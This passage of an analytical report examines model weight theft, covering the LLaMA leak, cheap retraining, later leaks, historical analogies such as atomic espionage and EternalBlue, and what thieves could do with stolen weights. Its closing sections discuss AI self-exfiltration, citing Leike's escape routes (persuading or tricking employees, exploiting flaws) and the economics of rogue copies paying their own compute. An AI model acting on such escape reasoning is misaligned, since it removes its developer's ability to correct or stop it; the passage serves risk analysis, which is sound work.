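On 10 March, a week after the torrent appeared, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program that runs LLaMA on an ordinary processor with the weights rounded to 4 bits.

Reading the weights from memory limits the speed here too. The table shows the limit for a laptop that reads 100 gigabytes per second, as some did in 2023.

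| Model | Memory for the weights at 4 bits | Fastest possible speed on the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 3.4 GB | 30 tokens per second |
| LLaMA-13B | 6.5 GB | 15 tokens per second |
| LLaMA-33B | 16 GB | 6 tokens per second |
| LLaMA-65B | 33 GB | 3 tokens per second |

Real speeds were lower and the files were slightly larger, but anyone with a good laptop could run the 13-billion-weight model. Touvron and colleagues report that this model did better than OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on most tests. Within days, somebody ran the smallest model on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer that costs less than $100, at about ten seconds per token.

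This was possible because Touvron and colleagues at Meta deliberately trained small models on far more text than the usual rule of the time recommended. Under that rule, a model with 10 billion weights would have been trained on 200 billion tokens, but Meta trained its 7-billion-weight model on a trillion. This is the trade-off Erdil describes, in which more training makes a model cheaper to run, and it benefited people who had paid for none of the training.

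So premise C, that the thief can afford to run the model, held for LLaMA almost without exception.

### Alpaca and Vicuna

The leaked models could continue a piece of text, but Meta hadn't trained them to follow instructions. Given a question, a model might reply with more questions. Two university projects showed that this was cheap to fix.

Researchers at Stanford released Alpaca on 13 March. They paid less than $500 to have an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples of instructions and responses, then trained LLaMA-7B to imitate them. The training took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100. In the researchers' own blind comparison, Alpaca beat the OpenAI model 90 times and lost 89 times.

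At the end of March LMSYS, the group that would later test DeepSeek's serving system, announced Vicuna, a version of LLaMA-13B that it had fine-tuned on about 70,000 conversations shared online by ChatGPT users. The training cost about $300. LMSYS used GPT-4 to grade the models' answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's score was more than 90% of ChatGPT's.

| Chatbot | Cost of retraining | Cost of training the LLaMA model underneath | Ratio |
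|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion weights) | under $600 | $165,000 | at least 275 |
| Vicuna (13 billion weights) | about $300 | $270,000 | 900 |

Without LLaMA, either team would have had to spend hundreds of times as much. This fits premise B, that whoever steals a model's weights gets what the training money paid for, though a university could perhaps have raised the sums involved here.

Stanford built Alpaca from weights that Meta had given it, according to VentureBeat, not from leaked files. Someone with the leaked weights could have done the same, and others soon did retraining of this kind in a few hours on a single consumer graphics card.

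The licence slowed down the people who obeyed it. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Stanford held back Alpaca's weights while it talked to Meta, and points out that bad actors would use the leaked model instead. LMSYS worked around the licence by publishing only the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's, which users had to add to their own copy of LLaMA. Anyone who had downloaded the torrent could do this as easily as an approved researcher.

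### Whether cheap imitation closed the gap

Some people inside the large companies thought they had lost their lead because of the leak. In May 2023 SemiAnalysis published an internal memo by a Google engineer, who claimed that hobbyists were doing things with $100 and 13 billion weights that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion.

Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained several models on ChatGPT's answers, including LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and the older GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights. They used between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data. Paid raters then compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and standard tests measured knowledge, programming and factual accuracy.

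The raters judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on the standard tests, the imitation models had closed little or none of the gap between the original models and ChatGPT. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without learning the facts, so raters who didn't check the facts couldn't tell the difference.

One set of results is for Natural Questions, a test made of factual questions that people had typed into Google.

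| Model | Score on Natural Questions |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 20 |
| LLaMA-13B trained on a broad mix of ChatGPT's answers | 15 |
| LLaMA-13B trained on ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in the test | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 |

Broad imitation made the model worse at this test, while narrow imitation closed most of the gap. Someone who wants a model for one job may therefore come close to the imitated model's performance through imitation alone. Gudibande and colleagues found that starting with a bigger model improved general ability much more than adding imitation data did.

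This result casts doubt on Vicuna's 90% score, since GPT-4 may have rewarded the same surface qualities as the paid raters. It also makes weights more valuable to steal, because it suggests that the expensive part of a model is the original training, which a few hundred dollars of retraining can't replace.

Imitation has worked better since then. In January 2025, DeepSeek took a 32-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba and trained it on about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions from DeepSeek's own R1 reasoning model. The retrained model scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics competition, while OpenAI's o1-mini scored 63.6%. R1's examples contained full chains of reasoning, which ChatGPT's answers in 2023 did not. But DeepSeek also started from a much stronger model than LLaMA-13B, so the result is consistent with the earlier finding that the starting model matters most.

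### How far LLaMA was behind GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, eleven days after the torrent appeared. The GPT-4 technical report gives results for several of the tests used in the LLaMA paper, including MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), HumanEval (short programming problems) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

| Test | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.4% | 70.0% | 86.4% |
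| HumanEval | 23.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| GSM8K | 50.9% | 57.1% | 92.0% |

LLaMA-65B got 2.7 times as many MMLU questions wrong as GPT-4. It also did worse on all three tests than GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. The GSM8K comparison slightly favors GPT-4, because OpenAI had included some of that test's practice problems in the training text. Using more computing power to answer each question didn't close the gap with GPT-4. When Touvron and colleagues had LLaMA-65B attempt each GSM8K problem 100 times and took the most common answer, its score rose to 69.7%.

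How much the leak narrowed the gap depends on which models people could already download. The LLaMA paper gives MMLU scores for two of them, GPT-NeoX-20B from the volunteer group EleutherAI and Flan-T5-XXL from Google.

| Best free model before the leak | Its MMLU score | Gap to GPT-4 before | Gap to GPT-4 after | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 33.6% | 52.8 points | 23.0 points | 56% |
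| Flan-T5-XXL | 55.1% | 31.3 points | 23.0 points | 27% |

Flan-T5-XXL is the stricter comparison, but Google had trained it on many tasks in a format similar to MMLU's, so its MMLU score probably exaggerates how useful it was for other things. When Touvron and colleagues briefly trained LLaMA-65B in a similar way, its score rose to 68.9%, which would have reduced the gap to 17.5 points.

The leaked LLaMA was better than the models the public could already run privately, but it was no better than ChatGPT, which was free to use. It did give users more control, because they could retrain it and no company could see what they asked it.

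### How long the advantage lasted

The leak brought open access to a model of LLaMA's quality forward by only about four and a half months. On 18 July 2023, Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download and let most companies use it commercially. Its largest version, with 70 billion weights, scored 68.9% on MMLU.

Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, thought it had even less effect. He told VentureBeat in June that it wouldn't have made much difference if LLaMA had never come out, because a research institute in the United Arab Emirates had just released Falcon, a model with 40 billion weights that he considered better. Falcon did worse on MMLU, scoring about 56% to LLaMA-65B's 64% when Hugging Face ran the test that month with MMLU's original scoring method. But Manning's broader point seems right, since the LLaMA paper described the training data in detail and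 the company Together was already leading a project to reproduce it.

The estimate of four and a half months assumes that Meta would have published Llama 2 in July anyway, but the leak may have changed Meta's plans. LLaMA's popularity showed that outsiders would improve Meta's models for free, and once the weights were out, Meta had less to lose by giving away their successor. If that persuaded Meta to publish its later models too, the estimate greatly understates the leak's effect. But Meta had been more open than its rivals for years, and its announcement in February already presented access for researchers as a commitment to open science.

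### The senators' letter and the evidence of misuse

On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, 2023). They warned of spam, fraud, malware and harassment. They argued that Meta should have known the weights would spread, and asked how many researchers it had approved, what safeguards it had used, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's servers instead.

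The senators' letter reports that, when asked to write a note pretending to be someone's son who needs money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA wrote it. This shows that LLaMA had fewer safeguards, but not that anyone had used it for such a scam. The only actual misuse of LLaMA in the letter was on the dating app Tinder, where people had used it to write profiles and automate conversations. The letter also mentions that Stanford took down its public demonstration of Alpaca, which had given false and troubling answers. The more serious harms it lists, such as fake pornography and malware, came from Stable Diffusion, an openly published image generator, and from ChatGPT, whose weights had never leaked.

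Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but he told Meta's staff that week that the company remained committed to "an open science-based approach to AI research". Llama 2 came out six weeks after the letter.

Vipul Ved Prakash, the head of Together, told VentureBeat that spammers wouldn't bother with language models because they had much cheaper ways to write messages. He knew the spam business from helping to build a widely used anti-spam system, but he also had an interest in keeping models open. By his reasoning, weights are worth little to a criminal whose existing methods already work.

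Later evidence is also thin. In July 2023, four months after the leak, the security firm SlashNext reported that WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals, had apparently been built on GPT-J, a free 2021 model weaker than LLaMA. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a tool for military intelligence on an early Llama model with 13 billion weights. By then Llama 2 was also available in that size, so they wouldn't have needed a leaked copy.

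All this suggests that the leak did little serious harm. But a person who runs a model at home leaves no record with any company, so some fraud with LLaMA probably went unnoticed.

### NovelAI and miqu

In October 2022, hackers stole weights from NovelAI, a small company that sells subscriptions to tools for writing stories and making pictures. They broke into its code repositories and took its software and an image generator it had launched three days earlier. The files soon appeared as a torrent, and hobbyists mixed the weights into their own models for drawing in the style of Japanese animation.

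NovelAI had built the image generator by retraining Stable Diffusion, which anyone could already download, so the thieves got only the benefit of that retraining. NovelAI survived the theft and went on to train better models and sell access to them. This somewhat supports Banerjee's view that a thief will struggle to take a developer's customers, though NovelAI's survival in a niche market is weak evidence of what would happen to a larger company.

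In January 2024, an anonymous user put a model called miqu on Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that Mistral sold but hadn't published. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2. The leaked version had rounded weights and a watermark. Mensch suggested on the model's page that the user might credit Mistral. In February, Mistral released a better model.

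| Leak | How the weights got out | What the owner had built on | Secret before the leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI (October 2022) | Hackers broke in | Stable Diffusion, free to download | Yes |
| LLaMA (March 2023) | Probably through an approved recipient | Nothing, since Meta trained it from the start | No, Meta had shared it with researchers |
| miqu (January 2024) | Through a customer's employee | Llama 2, free to download | No, Mistral had shared it with customers |

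Two of these leaks came through people the owner had trusted with the files. Today's leading developers avoid this risk by letting customers use a model without giving them the weights. But they still rely on the security of organisations they don't control when they run a model in another company's data centres or have outside experts inspect it.

### Why LLaMA is a poor guide to the theft of a frontier model

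LLaMA wasn't the best model of its time, so the small effects of its leak are weak evidence that the theft of the best model would also have small effects. In March 2023, a criminal could get better help from ChatGPT than from LLaMA-65B, at least with requests that ChatGPT didn't refuse. If someone stole a model that its developer had judged too dangerous to release, no publicly available model would offer comparable help.

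Before the leak, Meta had also given the weights to outsiders and published the architecture and the code for running them. The case therefore makes theft look easier than it is. Someone who steals a closed model could have trouble running it without the architecture or code, and the leak gives no evidence of how hard it is to break into a developer's systems.

LLaMA is also a misleading precedent because of its size. At 4 bits, LLaMA-65B takes up 33 gigabytes and Kimi K2.6 594, or 18 times as much. Only a small fraction of the people who ran LLaMA at home could run a stolen model of that size at a useful speed. Much of the progress in March 2023 came from many people experimenting and sharing what worked. A gang that wants to keep its theft secret can't ask strangers for help in the same way.

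But the gang can use the software those strangers built. Gerganov's llama.cpp now supports many kinds of models, and years of work have made it faster and reduced the memory it needs. The same is true of the free programs for serving models and removing their refusals. In March 2023 someone had to write this software before most people could use LLaMA, whereas a thief today can download it on the day of the theft.

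### The record up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, no developer or government has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights, and the closest incidents involved something else.

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023. The hacker stole details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an employee forum, but didn't reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. In September 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Claude to break into OpenAI as part of a security test. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that they reached its private code. A group also got into Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, but nobody has reported that it copied the model's weights.

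The American accusations against Chinese companies are about distillation. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, Anthropic says that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot created more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and used them for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. A company with Claude's weights would have had little reason to do this, since it could have generated as many answers as it liked on its own chips. This is evidence that the three companies didn't have the weights at the time, but it doesn't show whether anyone else did.

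The public record would probably not include every theft. OpenAI told its employees about the 2023 break-in but not the public or the FBI, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no customer information and seemed to have no ties to a foreign government. The press reported the break-in more than a year later.

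## Theft of older technologies: atomic bombs, industrial secrets and hacking tools

Since nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model, the best evidence on how far theft can close a gap comes from older technologies. Soviet spies probably brought the first Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two. East Germany spied on West German industry for two decades and closed roughly a twentieth of the productivity gap. Attackers used hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA) to do billions of dollars of damage within three months after the tools were published, although a free patch was already available. Stolen weights work immediately, like the hacking tools, but using them on a large scale requires industrial facilities, as the bomb did.

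### What Soviet spies passed on

In July 1941 a committee of British physicists, code-named MAUD, concluded that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb. A Soviet agent got its report to Moscow by October. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet project, says Moscow did nothing with it at first. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap.

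The most useful material came later from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. Soviet scientists had no plutonium to experiment on, so they didn't know that its atoms split spontaneously at a high rate, which rules out the simplest bomb design. Fuchs told them this and described the American solution in detail. After the war, according to *Notes on Dark Sun*, a physicist who joined the Soviet secret police found about 10,000 pages of atomic reports in its safes, most of them American.

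The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, used the American plutonium design. Yulii Khariton, who led the design work, told Holloway that he and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, had copied it because they were under pressure to be quick.

Most estimates hold that spying saved the Soviet bomb project two years or less. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the bomb by one to two years, according to Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov recalled that all the spies together saved one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone. A biography of another spy, Melita Norwood, credits her with saving five years, but History News Network's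 *British spy Melita Norwood helped speed up USSR's atomic bomb programme* calls the book controversial and notes that its author was her friend.

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for 4.1 years after its first test. The table shows how much longer this monopoly would have lasted without the spies.

| Time the spies saved | Soviet test without them | American monopoly without them | Share of the monopoly removed |
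|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | early 1950 | 4.6 years | 11% |
| 1 year | 1950 | 5.1 years | 20% |
| 2 years | 1951 | 6.1 years | 33% |
| 5 years | 1954 | 9.1 years | 55% |

A saving of one to two years seems the most credible, because a Soviet scientist with every reason to play down the spies gave the same figure as Dean, who had no such reason. But *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) argues that it is hard to put any number on the saving, since Soviet scientists repeated all the work themselves. They had to, because they couldn't be sure that Fuchs's description was reliable, as The New York Review of Books explains in a review of Holloway's history.

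A thief can check stolen weights much more easily. Once the model runs, the thief could find out with an afternoon of test questions whether it is as good as the original.

### Uranium and reactors

Wellerstein also points out that most of the work goes into making the plutonium or enriched uranium rather than designing the weapon. Holloway gives official figures for how many people worked on the Soviet project in 1951.

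| Work | People |
|---|---|
| Mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany | 200,000 |
| Prospecting for uranium and mining it in the Soviet Union | over 100,000 |
| Construction | over 200,000 |
| Weapons laboratory, enrichment plants, plutonium production and similar work | about 100,000 |

About half of these people were looking for uranium or digging it up, and Fuchs's description of the bomb didn't help them. In August 1945 the Soviet Union still didn't know where most of its uranium would come from. Soviet scientists sent to Germany that May had found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a town there. Kurchatov estimated that it saved a year in building the first experimental reactor, which is about as much time as the spies saved according to the lower estimates.

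Kurchatov originally planned to have a bomb in 1947. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, attributes the delay mostly to the shortage of uranium, run-down heavy industry and the competing needs of the civilian economy. Stalin overcame these obstacles by taking factories from occupied countries and forcing his own population to go without. The Soviet project took four years from the start of the crash programme, about as long as the American one, even though the Americans began without knowing whether a bomb would work. Gordin notes that no country has built its first bomb faster than the United States did.

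Part of the explanation is that the design and the plutonium could be worked on in parallel. If the design takes $T_d$ years and the plutonium takes $T_p$, the bomb is ready after

$$\max(T_d, T_p) \text{ years}.$$

Suppose designing the bomb takes three years and making the plutonium takes four, with both done at the same time. A spy who cuts the design work to one year saves a lot of work, but the bomb still takes four years. The Soviet spies saved time mainly where they helped with the slower task, for example by showing which kinds of reactor were worth building.

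The same formula applies to a state that steals weights and wants to run millions of copies. If it needs three years to build the data centres, the theft gets it nothing on that scale until then. A state that already has large data centres doesn't have to wait. Even without them, a state can use stolen weights on four rented chips, whereas a bomb design is useless without plutonium.

The hydrogen bomb is evidence of how much a thief's own scientists matter. Fuchs passed on early American ideas for it in 1948, but they were misleading. Holloway has found no sign that the Soviet Union stole the design that worked, and thinks its physicists developed an equivalent themselves. They tested it in November 1955, three years after the first American test of such a bomb, whereas they had been four years behind on the atomic bomb even with the help of spies. A country with good researchers can therefore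 keep up even when it has nothing useful to steal, while a thief without them would have had to wait for another leak.

### Know-how that documents don't carry

In 1995 the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi proposed a more general reason why stolen documents are not enough. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* distinguishes explicit from tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definitions. Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols, so it can be "stored, copied and transferred by impersonal means". Tacit knowledge is what nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody could, such as an experienced engineer's sense of which shortcuts are safe. People learn it by working with someone who has it.

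MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude from the history of nuclear weapons, and from designers' recollections, that tacit knowledge is crucial to making them. If all the designers retired without training successors, anyone who later wanted a bomb would have to reinvent part of the craft, even with the old documents. They write in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory grew to several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

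But an American experiment in the 1960s suggests that newcomers can design a bomb without much of the inherited know-how. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and had them design one from unclassified sources. Within about three years they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. They did not have to build the bomb, which would have required most of what Dennis lists in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, including processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, and an organisation able to run a huge construction project.

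Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli's *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) argues that weapons have become harder to copy as they have become more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Before the First World War, Germany needed only a few years to build battleships like Britain's new *Dreadnought*. Despite extensive spying on the companies that make American stealth fighters, China has taken much longer to match them, and has had particular trouble with the engines.

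Know-how doesn't protect AI developers in the same way, because I-beams and turbine blades have to be manufactured and weights don't. Weights are explicit knowledge in the strictest sense, because they are a computer file, yet they contain skills that nobody knows how to write down. No programmer could list the rules by which a model finds a mistake in a program, but training has stored that skill in the weights, so anyone who copies the file gets it.

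The need for tacit knowledge therefore does little to stop someone who only wants to use a stolen model. It is a bigger obstacle for a thief who wants to train the next model, or for a state that has to make its own advanced chips.

### East Germany's informants

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, kept a database of everything its foreign informants sent home. According to *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a Barcelona School of Economics paper, the database lists 189,725 pieces of information received between 1970 and 1989, an average of 26 a day. Each entry gives the date of receipt and the source's code name.

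*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses this database to estimate what the spying was worth. It tests whether the productivity gap between East and West Germany narrowed more in industries about which the Stasi had received more information. The measure is total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

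One study estimates that East Germany's industrial espionage narrowed its productivity gap with West Germany. Without the spying, East German productivity as a share of West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. ITIF's *Industrial Espionage Reduced Productivity Gap* (2020), which summarises an earlier version of the study, puts West German productivity at 3.6 times East Germany's. Together, the two figures suggest that spying raised East German productivity from roughly 24% to 28% of West Germany's.

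| | With spying | Without spying |
|---|---|---|
| East German productivity as a share of West Germany's | 27.8% | 24.1% |
| Gap to West Germany | 72.2 points | 75.9 points |

Twenty years of spying closed 3.7 points of a 75.9-point gap, or about 5%.

Spying may not have caused all of this narrowing. The Stasi probably directed informants at the industries the government most wanted to develop, and those industries may also have received more investment. Glitz and Meyersson's working paper reports that the result holds after accounting for several other ways technology could have reached East Germany. This makes the investment explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The estimate also changed between versions of the study, and ITIF gives the earlier figure as 10.3%.

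The spying was still very profitable. According to ITIF, an €11 million programme produced €5.8 billion, more than 500 times its cost, and raised productivity in electronics by 41%. A theft can therefore return hundreds of times its cost and still leave the thief far behind. The same could happen with stolen weights, because a thief could profit from a low-cost theft while lacking the other things needed to catch up.

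A few high-quality pieces of information accounted for most of the gain, and industries whose technology was already close to West Germany's gained more. Both findings suggest that the theft of weights would hurt the developer more than the average effect implies. A complete set of frontier weights would be about as high-quality as stolen information can be, and a country with strong AI companies could use it at once. In the Soviet Union, by contrast, stolen technology often led to dead ends because industry couldn't absorb it, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth?* (2017).

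Stealing may also weaken a country's own research. The Diplomat argues that espionage competes with domestic research and development, and ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022) says that covert efforts produced fewer breakthroughs than direct research did. The Diplomat's claim is a commentator's judgement, not one of Glitz and Meyersson's estimates. Still, a ministry that receives a better model than its own laboratories can train might reasonably question whether to keep funding them. It might also use the model to speed up the laboratories' work, which East Germany could not do with stolen blueprints.

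The comparison with weights is poor in two other ways. The Stasi mostly stole information about how to make things, and East German factories still had to make them. The effect also built up through steady reports over two decades, whereas someone who steals one set of weights gets the whole benefit immediately, and that benefit then shrinks as better models appear.

### The NSA's hacking tools

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers said it had NSA hacking tools and would auction them. The bids came to about two bitcoins, then worth a little over $1,000. In April 2017 the group published many of the tools for free.

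One of them, EternalBlue, used a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. It could take over a machine across a network without the user doing anything. Former NSA staff told the New York Times that analysts had spent almost a year finding the flaw and writing the code. Once the Shadow Brokers published it, anyone could use the code for free.

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the repair |
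|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft publishes a repair, reportedly after a warning from the NSA | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry attack | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya attack | 105 |

WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded a ransom. It disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts. A security researcher limited the harm by finding a way to stop it within hours. NotPetya began in Ukraine, spread to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

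The sale price of a stolen tool is a poor measure of its danger. Nobody would pay much more than $1,000 for the NSA's tools at auction, and WannaCry's victims paid about $140,000 in ransom, yet WannaCry and NotPetya did billions of dollars of damage. Some of that damage would have happened without the leak, because NotPetya also collected passwords from the machines it infected and used them to enter others, including machines with Microsoft's patch.

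Most of WannaCry's victims used Windows 7 and hadn't installed a patch that had been free for two months. If a thief stole a model that was good at hacking, the danger would likewise last until the owners of vulnerable systems had installed the patches they needed, which can be long after those patches become available.

Like EternalBlue, weights cost almost nothing to copy and work on the first day. But a single patch makes EternalBlue useless against every computer that installs it, whereas a model that fails to get in through one flaw can look for another.

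Weights need much more powerful hardware than the NSA's hacking tools, which makes them harder to use. EternalBlue is a small program that runs on any ordinary computer, and WannaCry used each machine it infected to attack more. A model with a trillion weights can't run at a useful speed on a hospital's office computers, so a thief who wants to run more copies has to find more AI chips.

Weights are also easier than hacking tools to keep secret while in use, because a developer that sells access to a model sends customers only the model's answers. To use a hacking tool, the NSA had to send code to the target's computer, where the target could record it. The security firm Symantec found that a Chinese group was using versions of NSA tools in March 2016, five months before the Shadow Brokers appeared, and suggested that the group might have copied them from an attack on its own machines.

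Finally, the Shadow Brokers announced what they had, so the NSA could warn Microsoft about particular flaws, and once the tools were published every security company could study them. A thief who steals weights and keeps quiet gives no such warning. Even if the developer discovers the theft, it can't tell others which flaws to repair, because the thief may not yet have used the model to find them.

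## Criminal groups and AI systems that copy themselves

A criminal gang that steals model weights has no data centre to run them in, and neither does an AI system that has escaped from its developer. At mid-2026 rents, $1 million a year pays for between 12 and 44 AI chips, while Anthropic spends several thousand times that amount on serving its customers. This difference protects people when an attacker has to do more work than a defender, but it gives little protection when a few good copies of the model are enough to do the harm.

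### What $1 million a year buys

Suppose a gang has stolen a model the size of Kimi K2.6 and has $1 million to run it for a year. The model needs at least four B200 chips. Each chip costs about $23,000 a year at the retail rate of $2.60 an hour, or about $68,000 at the on-demand rate of $7.80.

| | At $2.60 an hour | At $7.80 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, in sets of four | 44 | 12 |
| Copies at 32 tokens per second | 704 | 192 |
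| Copies at 111 tokens per second | 44 | 12 |
| Share of a developer's 100,000 chips | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 8,300 |

Developers don't publish how many chips they use for inference, but their spending allows a rough comparison. In early 2026, Anthropic's cost of revenue was running at $4.76 billion a year, and the gang's $1 million is about 0.02% of that. The gang's serving capacity is an even smaller fraction of Anthropic's, because a small operator can pay up to 30 times as much per token as a large one. If the gang paid 30 times as much, it would have about 1/140,000 of Anthropic's capacity.

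The gang can still get a lot done. At retail rental prices, its 704 copies generate almost two billion tokens a day, a little over 1% of what DeepSeek's whole service generated in a day in early 2025.

The gang could also spend the whole budget in one week. At the on-demand price, $1 million rents 760 chips for seven days, enough to run about 12,000 copies. A developer with 100,000 chips would have only 130 times as many chips. But the gang would have to find companies willing to rent that many chips to a stranger at short notice.

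### Harms that need few copies and contests that need many

Some contests depend on how much each side can search. Suppose an attacker and a defender both look for flaws in the same software, the defender has $R$ times as many copies of the same model, and the defender repairs each flaw as soon as it finds it. If both search at random, the attacker finds a given flaw first with probability $1/(R+1)$. If there are $W$ flaws and any one of them will do, the attacker's chance of finding at least one first is

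$$1 - \left(\frac{R}{R+1}\right)^{W}.$$

| Flaws in the software | Attacker's chance if the defender has 1,000 times as many copies | Attacker's chance if the defender has 10 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 10 | 1% | 61% |
| 100 | 10% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 63% | nearly 100% |

The protection from a thousandfold lead falls from excellent to poor as the number of flaws in the software rises from ten to a thousand. A company with a thousandfold lead that uses only 1% of its chips for defence is in the right-hand column. The assumption of instant repairs also favours the defender, since repairs can take months in practice. WannaCry spread two months after Microsoft had published the patch.

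In other cases, such as when someone needs a capable model's help to make a weapon, one copy may be enough, and the developer can't undo that help by running a million copies of its own. Defenders could use their computing power to develop medicines or better detection, but that may take years. Theft matters most for harms of this kind, because the stolen model gives the thief the only thing they lacked, and they need hardly any chips to use it.

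The computing lead protects best against a thief whose goal takes a huge amount of work, such as watching a whole population, out-researching a large company, or keeping control of thousands of networks while their owners fight back. A gang with 704 copies can't do any of these for long.

Fraud is harder to classify because one copy can run a scam, but the total damage grows with the number of copies. If a scam conversation takes 10,000 tokens, the gang's copies could write about 70 million conversations in a year. A developer's chips help stop this only if a bank or a phone company uses them to screen messages. The screeners don't know in advance which conversations are scams, so they have to read legitimate ones too. If one conversation in a thousand is a scam, having a similar model read them all would cost about $135 million, compared with about $135,000 for the scams alone.

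A thief with few chips could also publish the weights, and then the number of copies would no longer depend on the thief's budget. Banerjee suggests that activists who believe in open software might do this, but he thinks it very unlikely that such a group could break into a leading developer unless AI makes attacking computer systems much easier than defending them.

### Leike's argument about self-exfiltration

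An AI system that steals its own weights gains nothing from the saved training cost itself, because it would not have paid for that training anyway. It needs chips to run on, and money or stolen access to keep using them.

Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023) that the key question about a misaligned model, one that doesn't do what its developer intends, is whether it can steal its own weights. He counts a model as under its developer's control if the developer can restrict, move or delete it. For the near future, that mostly means the model runs on the developer's own servers. A model that misbehaves there may do harm, but the developer can stop it once it notices. If a copy runs on someone else's server, the developer has to ask the server's owner for help, and the owner may not answer. By then there may be backups elsewhere,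 so Leike thinks an escape is probably impossible to reverse.

He writes that a model could escape by persuading an employee to take the weights, tricking an employee into doing so, or exploiting a flaw in the systems that run it. He expects that keeping itself running afterward would be easier for the model than escaping, because many more people could rent a server and run a model on it than could steal weights from a leading developer. The model wouldn't need to know how to train models, only how to install and debug software for running them. He also points out that a model able to get past good security must be more capable and could therefore do more harm.

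But Leike did not expect an escaped model to keep up with its developer. It would need many chips and world-class research skills to build a better model. If it had those skills, the developer could use its own copy of the model for the same research, with far more chips. The escaped model could try to retrain itself, but it would then have to make sure the new version had the intended goals, which its developer had failed to do. Leike thought it might instead settle for earning enough to pay its cloud bills, possibly through crime, in which case other criminals might steal it again. He considered this harmful but not necessarily catastrophic.

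The open-weight models of 2026 make an escaped model's income less secure than it looked in 2023. If free models match the escaped model within four to seven months, anyone can download one of them and compete for the same income.

### Earning the rent

In 2024 METR published an analysis of what it calls rogue replication. The analysis treats AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat, according to Air, Volkov and colleagues' *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). How many such agents there could be depends on what each copy earns and what its chips cost.

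Suppose the system pays its rent a month ahead and spends everything it earns on the next month's chips. If each copy earns $e$ and costs $c$, then $n$ copies become

$$n \left(\frac{e}{c}\right)^{m}$$

after $m$ months. If 64 copies each pay $12 a day in rent and earn $15, there are about 930 of them after a year. If each earns $10, there are seven. A difference of a few dollars a day decides whether the system grows or dies out.

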